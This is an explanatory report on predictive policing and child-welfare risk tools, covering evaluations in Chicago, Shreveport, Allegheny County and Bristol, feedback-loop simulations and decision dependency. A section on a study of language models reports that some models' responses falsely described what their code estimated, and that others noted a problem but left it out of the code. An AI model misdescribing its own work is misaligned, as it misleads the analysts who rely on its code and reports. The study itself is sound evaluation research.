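The research organisation RAND evaluated a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, in 2012. The city's police had built it to estimate the chance of at least one property crime over the next month in each 400-by-400-foot square. Three districts received maps that highlighted squares with a predicted chance of 40% or more. Three similar districts used conventional maps of recent crimes. Both groups had overtime money for special operations, so the experiment tested what the predictions added.

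RAND found no statistically significant difference in property crime. The experiment could have missed a real benefit, because it covered only six districts and monthly crime counts varied widely. The police also did not carry it out as planned. They never held the monthly meetings meant to set a common strategy, and the hours officers spent on the programme fell by more than 60%.

Property crime in two of the three districts with predictive maps fell by 35% relative to their comparison districts during the first four months, when effort was high. Officers in those two districts patrolled intensively and asked residents about recent burglaries and thefts. The drop did not last, and RAND could not tell whether the tactics had caused it. The third district, which used different tactics and fewer hours, saw no significant change. RAND doubted that police needed a predictive map when a traditional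 one was available, though it thought either could help officers new to an area.

Some results are more favourable. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a review by an American think tank, reports that crime fell by 8% and 9% in two Atlanta zones that tried PredPol in 2013, while it rose in other zones. It gives more weight to risk terrain modelling, an openly published method that forecasts crime from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings. Evaluations in several cities, including Newark and Kansas City, found less crime where police and their partners tailored their response to the places the method identified. Because the method identifies features that may make a place dangerous, an agency can respond with something other than a patrol, such as dealing with a vacant building.

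There was never strong independent evidence that the commercial software worked. A 2024 review screened 161 studies of place-based prediction and found only six that met its highest standard. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020 after its police inspector general found too little data to show that the software reduced crime. Kent had already cancelled its contract. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired its engineers and moved its customers to a similar product. SoundThinking said it had not bought the code for Geolitica's prediction model.

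### Chicago's list of people

A forecast about a person, unlike one about a street, may lead the police to watch, visit or question that person. The best-studied example is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List. In March 2013 the Chicago police sent district commanders the names of 426 people whom a model had rated at very high risk of being killed.

The first version of the model counted how often, over five years, a person had been arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim, or with someone who had been arrested alongside such a victim. It gave more weight to recent links. Staff at police headquarters then adjusted the list using their own intelligence.

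*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is RAND's evaluation of the pilot. The researchers could build a comparison group because the police had left some high-scoring people off the list. They started with 17,754 other arrestees who had links to homicide victims and weighted them to resemble the listed people in age, criminal record and earlier contact with the police. Listed people still had somewhat higher risk scores, so the researchers adjusted for that too.

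The list did not protect the people on it, who were no less likely to be shot or killed over the following year than similar people not on it. Homicides in the city were falling, but the decline had begun before the list existed.

People on the list were, however, 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, though this result rests on only nine arrests. The police suggested that officers had used the list of possible victims to look for suspects after shootings. Saunders and colleagues found no convincing evidence that the list had led people to commit more shootings, but could not rule that out.

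Only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year were among the 426 people on the list. People on the list were about 233 times as likely to be killed as an average resident with no criminal record, but 423 of them were not killed.

Even a perfectly accurate list might have achieved little, because commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with it. Most told officers to make contact with the people named, many of whom the police already saw often. In more than two-thirds of the commanders' presentations that the researchers observed at police management meetings, nobody mentioned the list.

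When RAND published its evaluation, the police replied that they were already using version 5. The model's developers at the Illinois Institute of Technology reported that, of the 400 people a newer version ranked highest, 29% were involved in gun violence within 18 months. In the pilot, about 7% of listed people were shot or arrested for a shooting within a year. The later versions probably did predict better, although the longer period explains some of the increase. But nobody had independently evaluated versions 2 to 5, and even with a more accurate list, the police would still have needed a plan.

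The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes those later versions in detail. The programme had grown from 426 people to nearly 400,000. Anyone arrested in the previous four years, even for a minor offence, received a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrest record did not. The police did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so the scores did not reflect anything a person had done, or stopped doing, in that time. Some records lacked the person's age at latest arrest, a factor that strongly affected the score, and others showed people committing crimes after they had died.

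Officers often misunderstood what a score meant. One district commander guessed that 95% of scored people were gang members or associates, but police records listed only 16% as confirmed members. Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and some arrest reports included them. The police also shared them with the county sheriff and prosecutors without guidance on how to use them. People who received a warning visit because of their score could face harsher charges after a later arrest, even if they had no convictions.

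The police ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant ran out. The inspector general found that the police had made no plan to maintain it and had not obtained the model from the university.

Focusing on a small number of people can reduce violence. R Street describes strong evidence for focused deterrence, in which police and community groups warn people at high risk of violence and offer them help. But in the programmes that Saunders and colleagues reviewed, police and community members chose the participants by hand, so the programmes' success is better evidence for focused deterrence than for algorithmic lists.

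The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used an algorithm to pick out likely offenders, including children, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes, often at night. In a 2024 settlement, the office admitted violating residents' constitutional rights and agreed to end the programme permanently.

### Thirteen models in Avon and Somerset

Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, used prediction much more widely, creating at least 23 models for purposes ranging from finding likely burglars to predicting who would go missing. In a 2026 investigation, the newsroom Liberty Investigates and the magazine WIRED obtained performance data for 13 of them, covering 2017 to 2024. Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that the auditing firm Eticas reviewed more than 36,000 performance scores and found low precision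 in most of the models.

The model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10% for more than three years. The force said it had never deployed the model, and that audit figures kept accumulating because an automated process continued to test an old file nobody had deleted. If so, the model's errors did not lead officers to the wrong people. The case still shows that an auditor needs to know which models are in use as well as how they score.

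The force does use the Offender Management App, which was designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. According to audit figures the force provided in July 2025, the app's model identifies one in three of the people who go on to offend, and one in four of the people it flags do not offend. For every 1,000 future offenders, it would flag about 333, miss 667, and flag another 111 people who do not offend.

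A precision of 75% is far higher than Chicago's, but the two figures are not comparable. The force told John Pegram, who was listed in the app, that he had no risk score because it had not linked him to an offence in the past two years. If the model scores only people with recent links to crime, their base rate may be high, and choosing those with the most offences might work almost as well. The published figures do not include that comparison.

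They also do not show whether the model treats ethnic groups fairly. The force compared average scores for white people and people of colour and found no significant difference. Eticas objected that this did not test for discriminatory outcomes. Two groups can have the same average score and very different false positive rates. The force says it updates or turns off models when it finds problems, and is now looking for an independent party to review them. Bristol City Council had already stopped using two related models, which rated children's risk of exploitation, because its staff no longer trusted the results.

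### From patrol maps to traffic stops

Few police forces still buy predictive software as a separate product, according to R Street, but similar methods have moved into broader surveillance and intelligence systems. The European Union now bans systems that predict criminal behaviour by profiling individuals. In Britain, by contrast, the College of Policing wants to spread the AI tools that work. The College, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, is examining about 100 tools already in use, some of them predictive.

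The Border Patrol's monitoring of drivers may be the most far-reaching current example in the United States. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a national network of cameras that read licence plates. An algorithm flags unusual journeys based on a vehicle's origin, destination and route. Agents review the results and may ask local police to stop the driver. The officer then gives another reason for the stop, such as speeding or failing to signal. The agency says it uses plate readers to disrupt criminal networks, under a strict policy framework and within the Constitution.

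Nobody outside the agency knows how often these flags are right. One former agent said 85% of searches in a California programme found contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official from another region knew of no successful seizure based on travel patterns alone. Neither account is a measured rate of correct flags. Former officials said the agency tried to keep the programme out of police reports and court documents. If the official record of a fruitless search gives speeding as the reason for the stop, an outside evaluator can't count it as a false positive.

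One such search reached a jury. In 2022 sheriff's deputies in Bexar County, Texas, stopped Alek Schott at the Border Patrol's request after he had driven from Houston to a town near the Mexican border and back. They held him for more than an hour and found nothing, which the deputy who stopped him said happened nine times out of ten. In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. The verdict rested on evidence that Schott had not committed the alleged traffic violation and that the stop reflected a county policy or custom (Putman, 2026, *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case*). The jury did not have to decide whether his journey justified suspicion.

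The information behind such stops is also growing. *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (Cushing, 2026) relays a report that Border Patrol units now analyse Americans' financial activity to choose vehicles for local police to stop. Flock, a company that sells plate readers to police forces, has advertised software that alerts officers to suspicious travel patterns. Its newer AI system lets officers ask open-ended questions about plate readings, arrest records, case files and commercial data. Some forces already use it, according to *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns* (Stanley, 2026), an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against such surveillance. PredPol's forecasts named a crime, a place and a shift, so reporters could later check them against crime reports. An alert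 that a journey looks suspicious makes no such specific prediction, so it is much harder to prove wrong.

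## What happens when past decisions shape the data?

Reporters could test PredPol's forecasts against crime reports, but those reports, like the records that train the software, depend partly on where the police were looking. Past decisions can distort a tool's data in two ways. In a feedback loop, a tool's output changes the data later used to update it, as when officers follow a forecast to a street and record more crime there. In decision dependency, the outcomes in the training data already reflect what officials did about each case, which can spoil even the first version of a tool.

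### Drug crime in Oakland

The best-known demonstration of a feedback loop is a simulation. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. To check those records against a source other than the police, they estimated how many drug users lived in each square of the map. They did this by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics.

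By these estimates, drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many recorded drug arrests as places outside them. When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it mostly flagged places that were already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal among the two groups.

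So far the algorithm had only copied a bias in the records. The researchers then added the feedback loop. Whenever the algorithm flagged a square, they raised the number of crimes recorded there by 20%, assuming that officers find more crime where they spend more time. They fed the extra crimes into later forecasts, and the algorithm predicted an ever larger gap in crime between the flagged squares and the rest of the city.

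Critics objected that PredPol did not forecast drug crime and that people do not always take drugs at home. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the study used drug crime because health surveys offer an independent check on the police records, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing. The loop would appear even if the map of drug use were wrong, but it depends on the extra 20%, which the researchers assumed and did not measure.

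### An urn with two colours

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the loop with a model simple enough to solve exactly. One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each crime on record in B. Every day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random, send the officer to the area of that colour, and put the ball back.
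2. The officer discovers a crime with a probability equal to that area's true crime rate.
3. If the officer discovers one, add another ball of the same colour.

Suppose the two areas have the same crime rate. Patrols should then be split evenly, but nothing in the process moves the urn towards an even split. If 60% of the balls are red, the officer goes to A 60% of the time, and on average 60% of the new balls are red too. The long-run share of patrols in A is random. It follows a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. If the urn starts with one of each, every split is equally likely. Oakland's two busiest areas for drug crime had 609 and 379 recorded incidents. If an urn started with those numbers, the first area's share would nearly always settle between 58% and 65%, even if crime in the two areas were identical.

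Now suppose that the crime rate is 10% in A and 11% in B. With nA red and nB black balls in the urn, the chance that the next new ball is red is:

0.10 nA / (0.10 nA + 0.11 nB)

If the urn starts evenly split, this chance is 47.6%, the same as A's share of the crime. But once A's share of the balls has fallen to 47.6%, the chance drops to 45.2%, and it keeps falling. In the long run, B gets all the patrols, because the patrols already reflect the difference in crime and adding the new discoveries counts that difference again.

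The long-run outcome can take a very long time to appear. By the same formula, an urn that started with 100 balls of each colour would typically need more than 20 million discovered crimes before B received three-quarters of the patrols. The loop runs much faster in software that discards old records. When Ensign and colleagues gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day and used estimated drug-use rates for Oakland, nearly all patrols went to one area within 1,000 simulated days.

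How quickly patrols concentrate in one district also depends on the prediction method. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights, simulated two identical districts using a basic machine-learning classifier. In all ten runs, every patrol ended up in a single district, and each district was the one chosen in five runs. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one.

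### What residents' reports change

Police also hear about crimes from residents, and those reports come in wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose the software gives 90% of the weight to crimes that police discover and 10% to crimes that residents report, and that both kinds of record follow the true rates of 10% and 11%. If x is A's share of patrols, the urn settles where A's share of the new balls also equals x:

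x = (0.09x + 0.01) / (0.09x + 0.099(1 − x) + 0.021)

The top line is what A adds to the records each day, from discoveries and reports, and the bottom line is what both areas add. The solution is about 0.38, so A gets 38% of patrols although it has 48% of the crime. Other weights give very different results.

| Weight on crimes police discover | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
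| 99% | 9% |
| 90% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 0% | 48% |

Giving residents' reports even a small weight prevents the extreme result, and giving them equal weight almost removes the error when crime rates are this close. Ensign and colleagues stress that the error is larger when the areas' crime rates differ more, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

They also propose a correction that filters the software's input without changing the software. Suppose crime is equally common in both areas but the officer spends 90% of days in A. Police will discover nine crimes in A for every one in B. The correction discards each crime discovered in A with a probability of 90% and each crime discovered in B with a probability of 10%, so that on average the two areas contribute equally. An agency could instead keep every record and give less weight to discoveries in heavily patrolled areas, as survey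 statisticians do with groups they have over-sampled.

In tests with the Oakland data, the busiest area should have received 56.7% of patrols when paired with the second busiest. The uncorrected urn model, using only discovered crimes, sent 100% of patrols there, while the corrected model settled close to the right share. The correction also brought PredPol's forecasts, which had fluctuated wildly, to around the right share, though they were still noisy.

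The correction works because the model assumes that police discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much there is. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. In FRA's simulations, when nobody reported crime, all patrols could end up in the area with less crime if offences there were easier to see. For example, a patrol can spot street drug dealing more easily than business fraud.

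Victims' reports can also skew predictions. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) describes a simulation based on surveys of crime victims in Bogotá, Colombia. Predicted hot spots shifted from high-crime districts where few victims went to the police to districts with more reporting and sometimes less crime. A police force that relied on victims' reports instead of arrests would weaken the feedback loop, but it could still neglect people who do not trust the police enough to call them.

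### What real patrols show

The urn model leaves out deterrence. Its crime rates stay the same however often the officer visits, but real patrols may prevent crime as well as discover it. There is much less evidence from the field than from simulations, and the field results are mixed.

In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) re-examined the Los Angeles trial in which officers received either PredPol's map or an analyst's map each day. Two of the three had co-written the original study, most of whose authors had ties to PredPol. The racial mix of people arrested did not differ significantly between PredPol days and analyst days. There were roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes marked on the map on PredPol days, but those boxes also contained more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions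 and lower on PredPol days in the third, at 8.5% compared with 14.9%.

This is useful evidence that the software did not make arrests more unequal than the analysts' maps did, but it is little evidence about a feedback loop. The inputs were burglaries and car thefts, most of which victims report themselves. The two maps also alternated randomly by day within the same divisions, so any effect of patrols on the records would have carried over to days with either map. Brantingham and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for tools that use arrests or offences where officers have more discretion.

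*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) uses a better method to isolate the effect of patrols. In November 2019 a large American police force added two kinds of burglary to PredPol's inputs, which moved some of the boxes. PredPol kept calculating the old boxes without showing them to officers, so Jabri could compare similar places with and without the extra patrols. The patrols reduced serious crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes. Recorded traffic incidents seem to have risen, though this evidence is weaker. Racial disparities in arrests widened for both serious violence and traffic incidents. For violence, they widened because arrests of white people fell.

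Whether a feedback loop increases or reduces patrols in an area therefore depends on the type of crime. When officers look for traffic or drug offences, the ones they find add to the record, and the software sends more patrols. When their presence deters burglars, the record shrinks and the software may send them elsewhere. An agency can limit a runaway loop by leaving offences that officers mostly find themselves out of the data.

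Dropping the software would not necessarily remove the problem. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore with PredPol's algorithm and with ordinary hot-spot maps of the past month or year. Patrols became concentrated under all three methods. On average, PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crime in seven of eight settings, and in five it produced the smallest gap in police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods. In some settings the patrols drifted towards white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result.

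Semsar and colleagues conclude that PredPol's bias grew faster, so PredPol might do worse over a longer period. But on one of their measures, the one-month map deteriorated fastest in most settings. They also assume that each officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting any crime there, and that patrols prevent no crime. Their study is a good reason to compare a tool with the method it would replace, but it cannot show which one a city should use.

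### When help hides the risk

If patrols deter burglars, a street may look safe only because officers are there. This problem, called decision dependency, matters even more in welfare, where decisions are often meant to prevent the outcome a tool predicts.

Suppose a child-protection agency wants to know which children most need help, so it trains a tool to predict whether someone will report a child to its hotline again within six months. Past caseworkers recognised that the children in group A were in danger and gave most of their families services, and the services worked well.

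| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk without help | 40% | 20% |
| Children who received services | 900 | 0 |
| New reports among those children | 90 (10%) | None |
| New reports among the other children | 40 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Recorded rate for the whole group | 13% | 20% |

A tool that reproduced these records perfectly would rank group A below group B. If staff followed the ranking and stopped helping group A, 360 of the 900 children who used to receive services would have a new report, instead of 90. Retraining the tool on those results would put group A back at the top, but only after 270 more children had new reports.

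The 13% figure accurately summarizes what happened to such children under past practice, so more data or a better algorithm would not solve this problem. The mistake is using the figure to estimate what would happen without help.

Let X be everything the agency has recorded about a case when it decides whether to intervene. Let T be 1 if it intervened and 0 if it did not, and let Y be the recorded outcome. Y(0) is the outcome the child would have had without intervention. An ordinary tool estimates E[Y|X], the average recorded outcome among cases with the same recorded features. In group A this is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40%, or 13%. A call screener deciding whom to help needs E[Y(0)|X], which is 40% for group A.

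Nobody can observe Y(0) for a child who received help, but the agency can estimate it from similar children who did not:

E[Y(0)|X] = E[Y(0)|X, T = 0] = E[Y|X, T = 0]

This means training the tool only on cases that received no services. In group A, 40 of the 100 children without services had a new report, which gives the right answer of 40%.

The method depends on three assumptions. One is consistency: the recorded outcome of an untreated child must be the outcome without intervention, unaffected by what the agency did for other families. Another is overlap: some children of every relevant kind must have gone without help. If all 1,000 children in group A had received services, there would be no records from which to estimate that group's risk without services.

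Ignorability, also called exchangeability, is the hardest condition to satisfy. It requires that, among children with the same recorded features, the decision to help is unrelated to the risk without help. Suppose caseworkers left those 100 children alone because they had heard that a grandparent had moved in with each child, but never recorded it. Only 15 might then have had a new report, and the corrected tool would wrongly give everyone in group A a risk of 15%. The agency cannot detect this problem from its data, so it has to ask the caseworkers what they knew when they made their decisions.

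### A test on real hotline calls

In *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019), Coston, Mishler and colleagues tried the correction on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline. They built two models, separate from the county's screening tool, to predict a new report within six months. One used all the calls, and the other used only calls that staff had not sent for investigation.

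Suppose the county had used each model to choose half the calls for investigation, roughly the share it was already investigating. The ordinary model would have screened out nearly half of the cases in which a child later went into foster care, compared with 27% for the corrected model. The ordinary model's AUC for predicting foster placement was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, while the corrected model's was 0.62. This comparison treats placement as a sign of high risk, so it relies on caseworkers having generally placed the right children.

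A conventional test would have led the county to choose the wrong model. The ordinary model looked more accurate and better calibrated when judged against recorded outcomes, because those outcomes included children whom an investigation had made safer. The corrected model seemed to overestimate those children's risk.

Fairness measures can mislead in the same way. Coston and colleagues imagine a school that tutors only boys, because the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, and where everyone who is tutored passes. A tool that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will appear to raise false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flags are tutored and pass. A gap in false positive rates, like the one ProPublica found for COMPAS, is therefore harder to interpret when officials have acted to reduce the risk. Tools trained on past fraud investigations have a related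 problem, because an agency seldom knows whether the claims it never investigated were fraudulent.

### Do language models notice the problem?

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write the code for a predictive tool, which can leave the choice of target to the model. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would account for decision dependency. Each request described a prediction task, explained the data columns, gave ten example rows and asked for code. The three tasks were to predict new child-welfare reports, healthcare costs and jobseekers' earnings. In each task, an earlier intervention had affected some of the recorded outcomes, and the intended target was the outcome without that intervention.

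The researchers wrote seven versions of each request. The least detailed version gave no hint about the target. Others explained in ordinary language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, and the most detailed specified the target, the key assumption and the procedure. Every model answered each version 30 times for each of four datasets, two of them for child welfare, which produced 9,240 responses. Another language model graded the responses, and in a check on the newer models, its judgment of the code matched a researcher's in 104 of 105 cases.

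| Share of responses whose code addressed the problem | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no hint | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Older models, situation described | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Newer models, situation described | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Older models, full instructions | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Newer models, full instructions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

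The high score for employment may partly reflect what the models were trained on. The data came from a job-training study that researchers on cause and effect have analysed for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect that the models were trained on that literature. The child-welfare records were synthetic and new, so the 23% is probably a better guide to how the newer models would handle an agency's own files. Results varied widely between models. Without a hint, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code for the child-welfare task in 24 of 30 attempts, and its Fable 5.1 did so in seven.

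The newer models often described the problem without fixing it in their code. With no hint, 57% of their child-welfare responses explained that past interventions had affected the outcomes but supplied code that ignored this, compared with 40% for healthcare and 14% for employment. Many of these responses, including 63 of the 86 in child welfare, warned that the code predicted outcomes under past practice. A careful reader would have caught the problem from these warnings, but someone who only ran the code would have missed it. An Anthropic study that Zhang and Coston cite found that expert analysts usually accept an agent's choices of this kind.

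When the request described the situation, about 8% of the older models' responses falsely stated that the code estimated the intended target, or described the code inaccurately. Only 2 of 1,350 responses from the newer models did so.

A plain account of what the intervention does and how staff will use the predictions was almost always enough for the newer models to avoid the mistake, even when the account did not state the target. A caseworker with no training in statistics could write one. The results may not carry over to a messy real database, though, and the researchers graded the code without running it. They also tested only one kind of mistake. Healthcare cost, for example, remains a poor measure of medical need even when the code handles past treatment correctly.

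Even when the code is correct, the method's assumptions may also fail to hold. When told to train only on untreated cases, the newer models always did so, but only 21% of their responses named any assumption the method needs. Among the older models' responses that followed the instruction, about 2% named one. A language model that has seen a list of columns and ten rows can't determine whether call screeners relied on information they didn't record, so the agency would still have to find that out from its staff.

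## Why were child-welfare screening tools dropped or disputed?

Coston and colleagues tested their correction on calls to the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county has used its own tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, on such calls since August 2016 and has kept it despite years of criticism. Illinois, Oregon and the English city of Bristol stopped using tools that scored children's risk.

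### From a hotline call to a score

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report of abuse or severe neglect. For less serious concerns, such as truancy or a parent's drug use, a county can choose whether to investigate. The tool applies only to these discretionary reports, which make up about four in five reports.

In a review of research on the tool, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) says that a call screener records the allegation and the names of the people involved, and checks the names against the county's data warehouse. The software then calculates a score from 1 to 20 for each child.

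*Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes the tool's second version, which drew on child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, as well as the new allegation. The developers cut 451 variables to 126 using LASSO, a form of regression that discards variables that add little. This version predicted whether a child would be removed from home by court order within two years. The first version had also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The developers dropped that target in 2018, partly because repeated calls can come from a custody dispute, and partly because reporting was the stage at which Black children were most over-represented.

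Each score covers 5% of the children's records in the development data, so a score of 20 means the top 5%. Fewer than half of the children who score 20 go into foster care, so the score doesn't mean that removal is nearly certain.

Screeners see one result for the whole family, based on the child with the highest score. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) audited the tool. In an example from the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, three children aged 5, 10 and 15 have scores of 5, 10 and 18. Even if the caller is worried only about the five-year-old, the family counts as high risk.

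That label sets a default. If any child scores 18 or more and there is a child under 16 at home, the software hides the number and marks the report for investigation. If every child scores 12 or less and is at least seven years old, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

In 2019, the high-risk rule applied to 24% of reports, although only 15% of children's records in the development data had scores of 18 to 20. Using the highest score in each family probably explains much of the difference.

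### Danger, or contact with the authorities?

The most basic objection is to predicting removals, which, like the arrests that COMPAS predicts, depend partly on what officials decide. A high score may therefore reflect officials' habits as well as danger to the child. There may also be a feedback loop, because a high score makes an investigation more likely and an investigation can lead to removal.

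The tool's inputs raise a related problem because the county has the most data on people who have used its services or been in its jail. A parent who pays for private therapy probably leaves no record in its data warehouse. According to Youth Today, ACLU researchers found that using the county's mental health and other behavioural health programmes could add up to three points to a child's score. That can raise a score from 15 to 18, which triggers an investigation by default. Critics see a risk of discrimination against disabled parents, and the US Justice Department has scrutinised the tool.

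Some of the tool's predictors also draw on a family's past, which the family can't change. HRDAG (2023) quotes the audit's conclusion that these predictors cast "permanent suspicion" on a family and offer no means of recourse. The ACLU found that the tool's rules labelled 33% of Black households high risk, compared with 20% of other households.

Many local people share these worries. In seven discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and charity managers, the response was mostly negative, and some participants said the money would do more good if the county gave it to families. The county replied in its review that the concerns did not appear justified, and that nobody had shown participants the evidence on racial gaps. Pandey and Saxena (2026) argue in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* that agencies record public input in ways that filter out demands not to use a system at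 all. They say this happened in Allegheny during procurement and design, before any consultation began. The county says its process included community engagement and an ethical review, which found the tool appropriate.

### The developers' evidence

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledged that the tool might be predicting how officials respond rather than how much danger a child is in, so they compared its scores with hospital records, which caseworkers do not control. The table shows the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk report divided by the odds after any other report, so a value of 1 would mean no difference.

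| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The scores clearly reflect some real harm, not just the county's habits. But the link with injuries was weaker for Black children, so a high score was weaker evidence of danger for them. The developers also checked for a link with cancer, which maltreatment does not cause, and reported no strong one. That holds for children overall, but among non-Black children the odds of a cancer visit were 68% higher after a high-risk report, a difference too large to be explained by chance alone. Something other than maltreatment may therefore explain part of the link with injuries too.

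The second version stopped using welfare-benefit records in 2018 because their format had changed, which weakened one complaint about the inputs. The new model's AUC was 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for others. The developers had reported 0.77 to 0.78 for the first version, but later found that this was too high because siblings of children in the training data were also in the test data. Dropping the benefit records therefore seems to have reduced accuracy only slightly.

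The county also argues that the alternatives are worse. Before it had the tool, screeners investigated almost half of the reports that the tool would have rated lowest-risk and dismissed a quarter of those it would have rated highest-risk. These figures show bad decisions only if the tool's ratings are right. A more informative comparison comes from California, where researchers compared a tool modelled on Allegheny's with a questionnaire that caseworkers fill in. About two-thirds of states use a version of that questionnaire. Among the 7% of children whom the California tool rated riskiest, 75% went into foster care and 33% had a confirmed allegation of abuse. In a group of the same size that the questionnaire rated riskiest, the figures were 50% and 13%.

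### What changed after the tool arrived

The county commissioned an evaluation from Stanford University. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023) compared about 31,000 children reported before the tool existed with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. It also tracked mandatory abuse investigations, which the tool could not have affected, to identify changes that had other causes.

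The county investigated slightly more reports than before, and nearly all of the increase came from high-risk families. Removals within six months of an investigation fell by 2.7 percentage points. They also fell by 1.5 points in the mandatory cases, so if those cases show the general trend, about 1.2 points of the drop are unexplained. The tool may not have caused even that part, because Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they could not fully separate its effects from those of the pandemic or of policy changes made at the same time.

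Researchers who studied the Allegheny Family Screening Tool found that differences between Black and white children generally narrowed but did not disappear, and some widened. The county's own summary, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2024), gives a more positive account. It lists the racial gap in removals as "100%" eliminated, though it calls the evidence for this suggestive.

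Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023) also found in *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the tool reduced racial gaps. Two of the three helped build the tool. According to the county's account of their study, the racial gap in investigation rates among the highest-risk reports fell from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8.

These findings are compatible with the ACLU's figures of 33% and 20%. The evaluations compared how staff treated Black and white children with similar scores, while the ACLU counted who received high scores. A tool can make staff more consistent and still mark a larger share of Black families for investigation. Which effect matters more depends largely on whether the scores measure danger equally well for both groups. The hospital data suggest they do not.

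In October 2026, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still described the tool as in use. The page says the score estimates a child's likelihood of "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts whether the child will be removed from home.

### Illinois, Oregon and Bristol

Illinois stopped using a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback, which issued extreme warnings about many children and still missed some who died. Changing the warning threshold could not have fixed both problems.

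Oregon dropped its child-welfare screening tool in 2022. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites Oregon as an example of a state that has held back from such tools for fear of building in bias.

Bristol's models failed mainly because their data changed. In 2016 the city council and Avon and Somerset Police launched the Think Family Database, which holds records on almost half a million people, including police intelligence, mental health records, housing status and free school meals. Wilding and Burgess describe how officials used the database to score children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. For the first model, the charity Barnardo's supplied anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have suffered sexual abuse, and the software searched for others with similar characteristics.

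Gary Davies, who led the project for the council, recalled that social workers already knew most of the children who initially scored highest. The police then decided to use the same models across all five council areas they covered. Talks about sharing data with the other councils stalled, so the police stopped using Bristol's council data and relied on their own. Police records covered victims and perpetrators of crime, but lacked the wide range of social information the models had used before.

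Council staff soon noticed that vulnerable children were missing from the results. One wrote that people who had been victims of sexual offences in the past month scored below burglars. Another stopped checking all 30 names on the list because it took too long.

Social Finance, a non-profit, reviewed the project in 2023. It found the database useful to child protection staff but called the risk models the weakest element. The reviewers wanted to test the models, but nobody could find the source code or the list of variables. By June 2023 the council had stopped using both models, and neither it nor the police appears to have kept a record of why.

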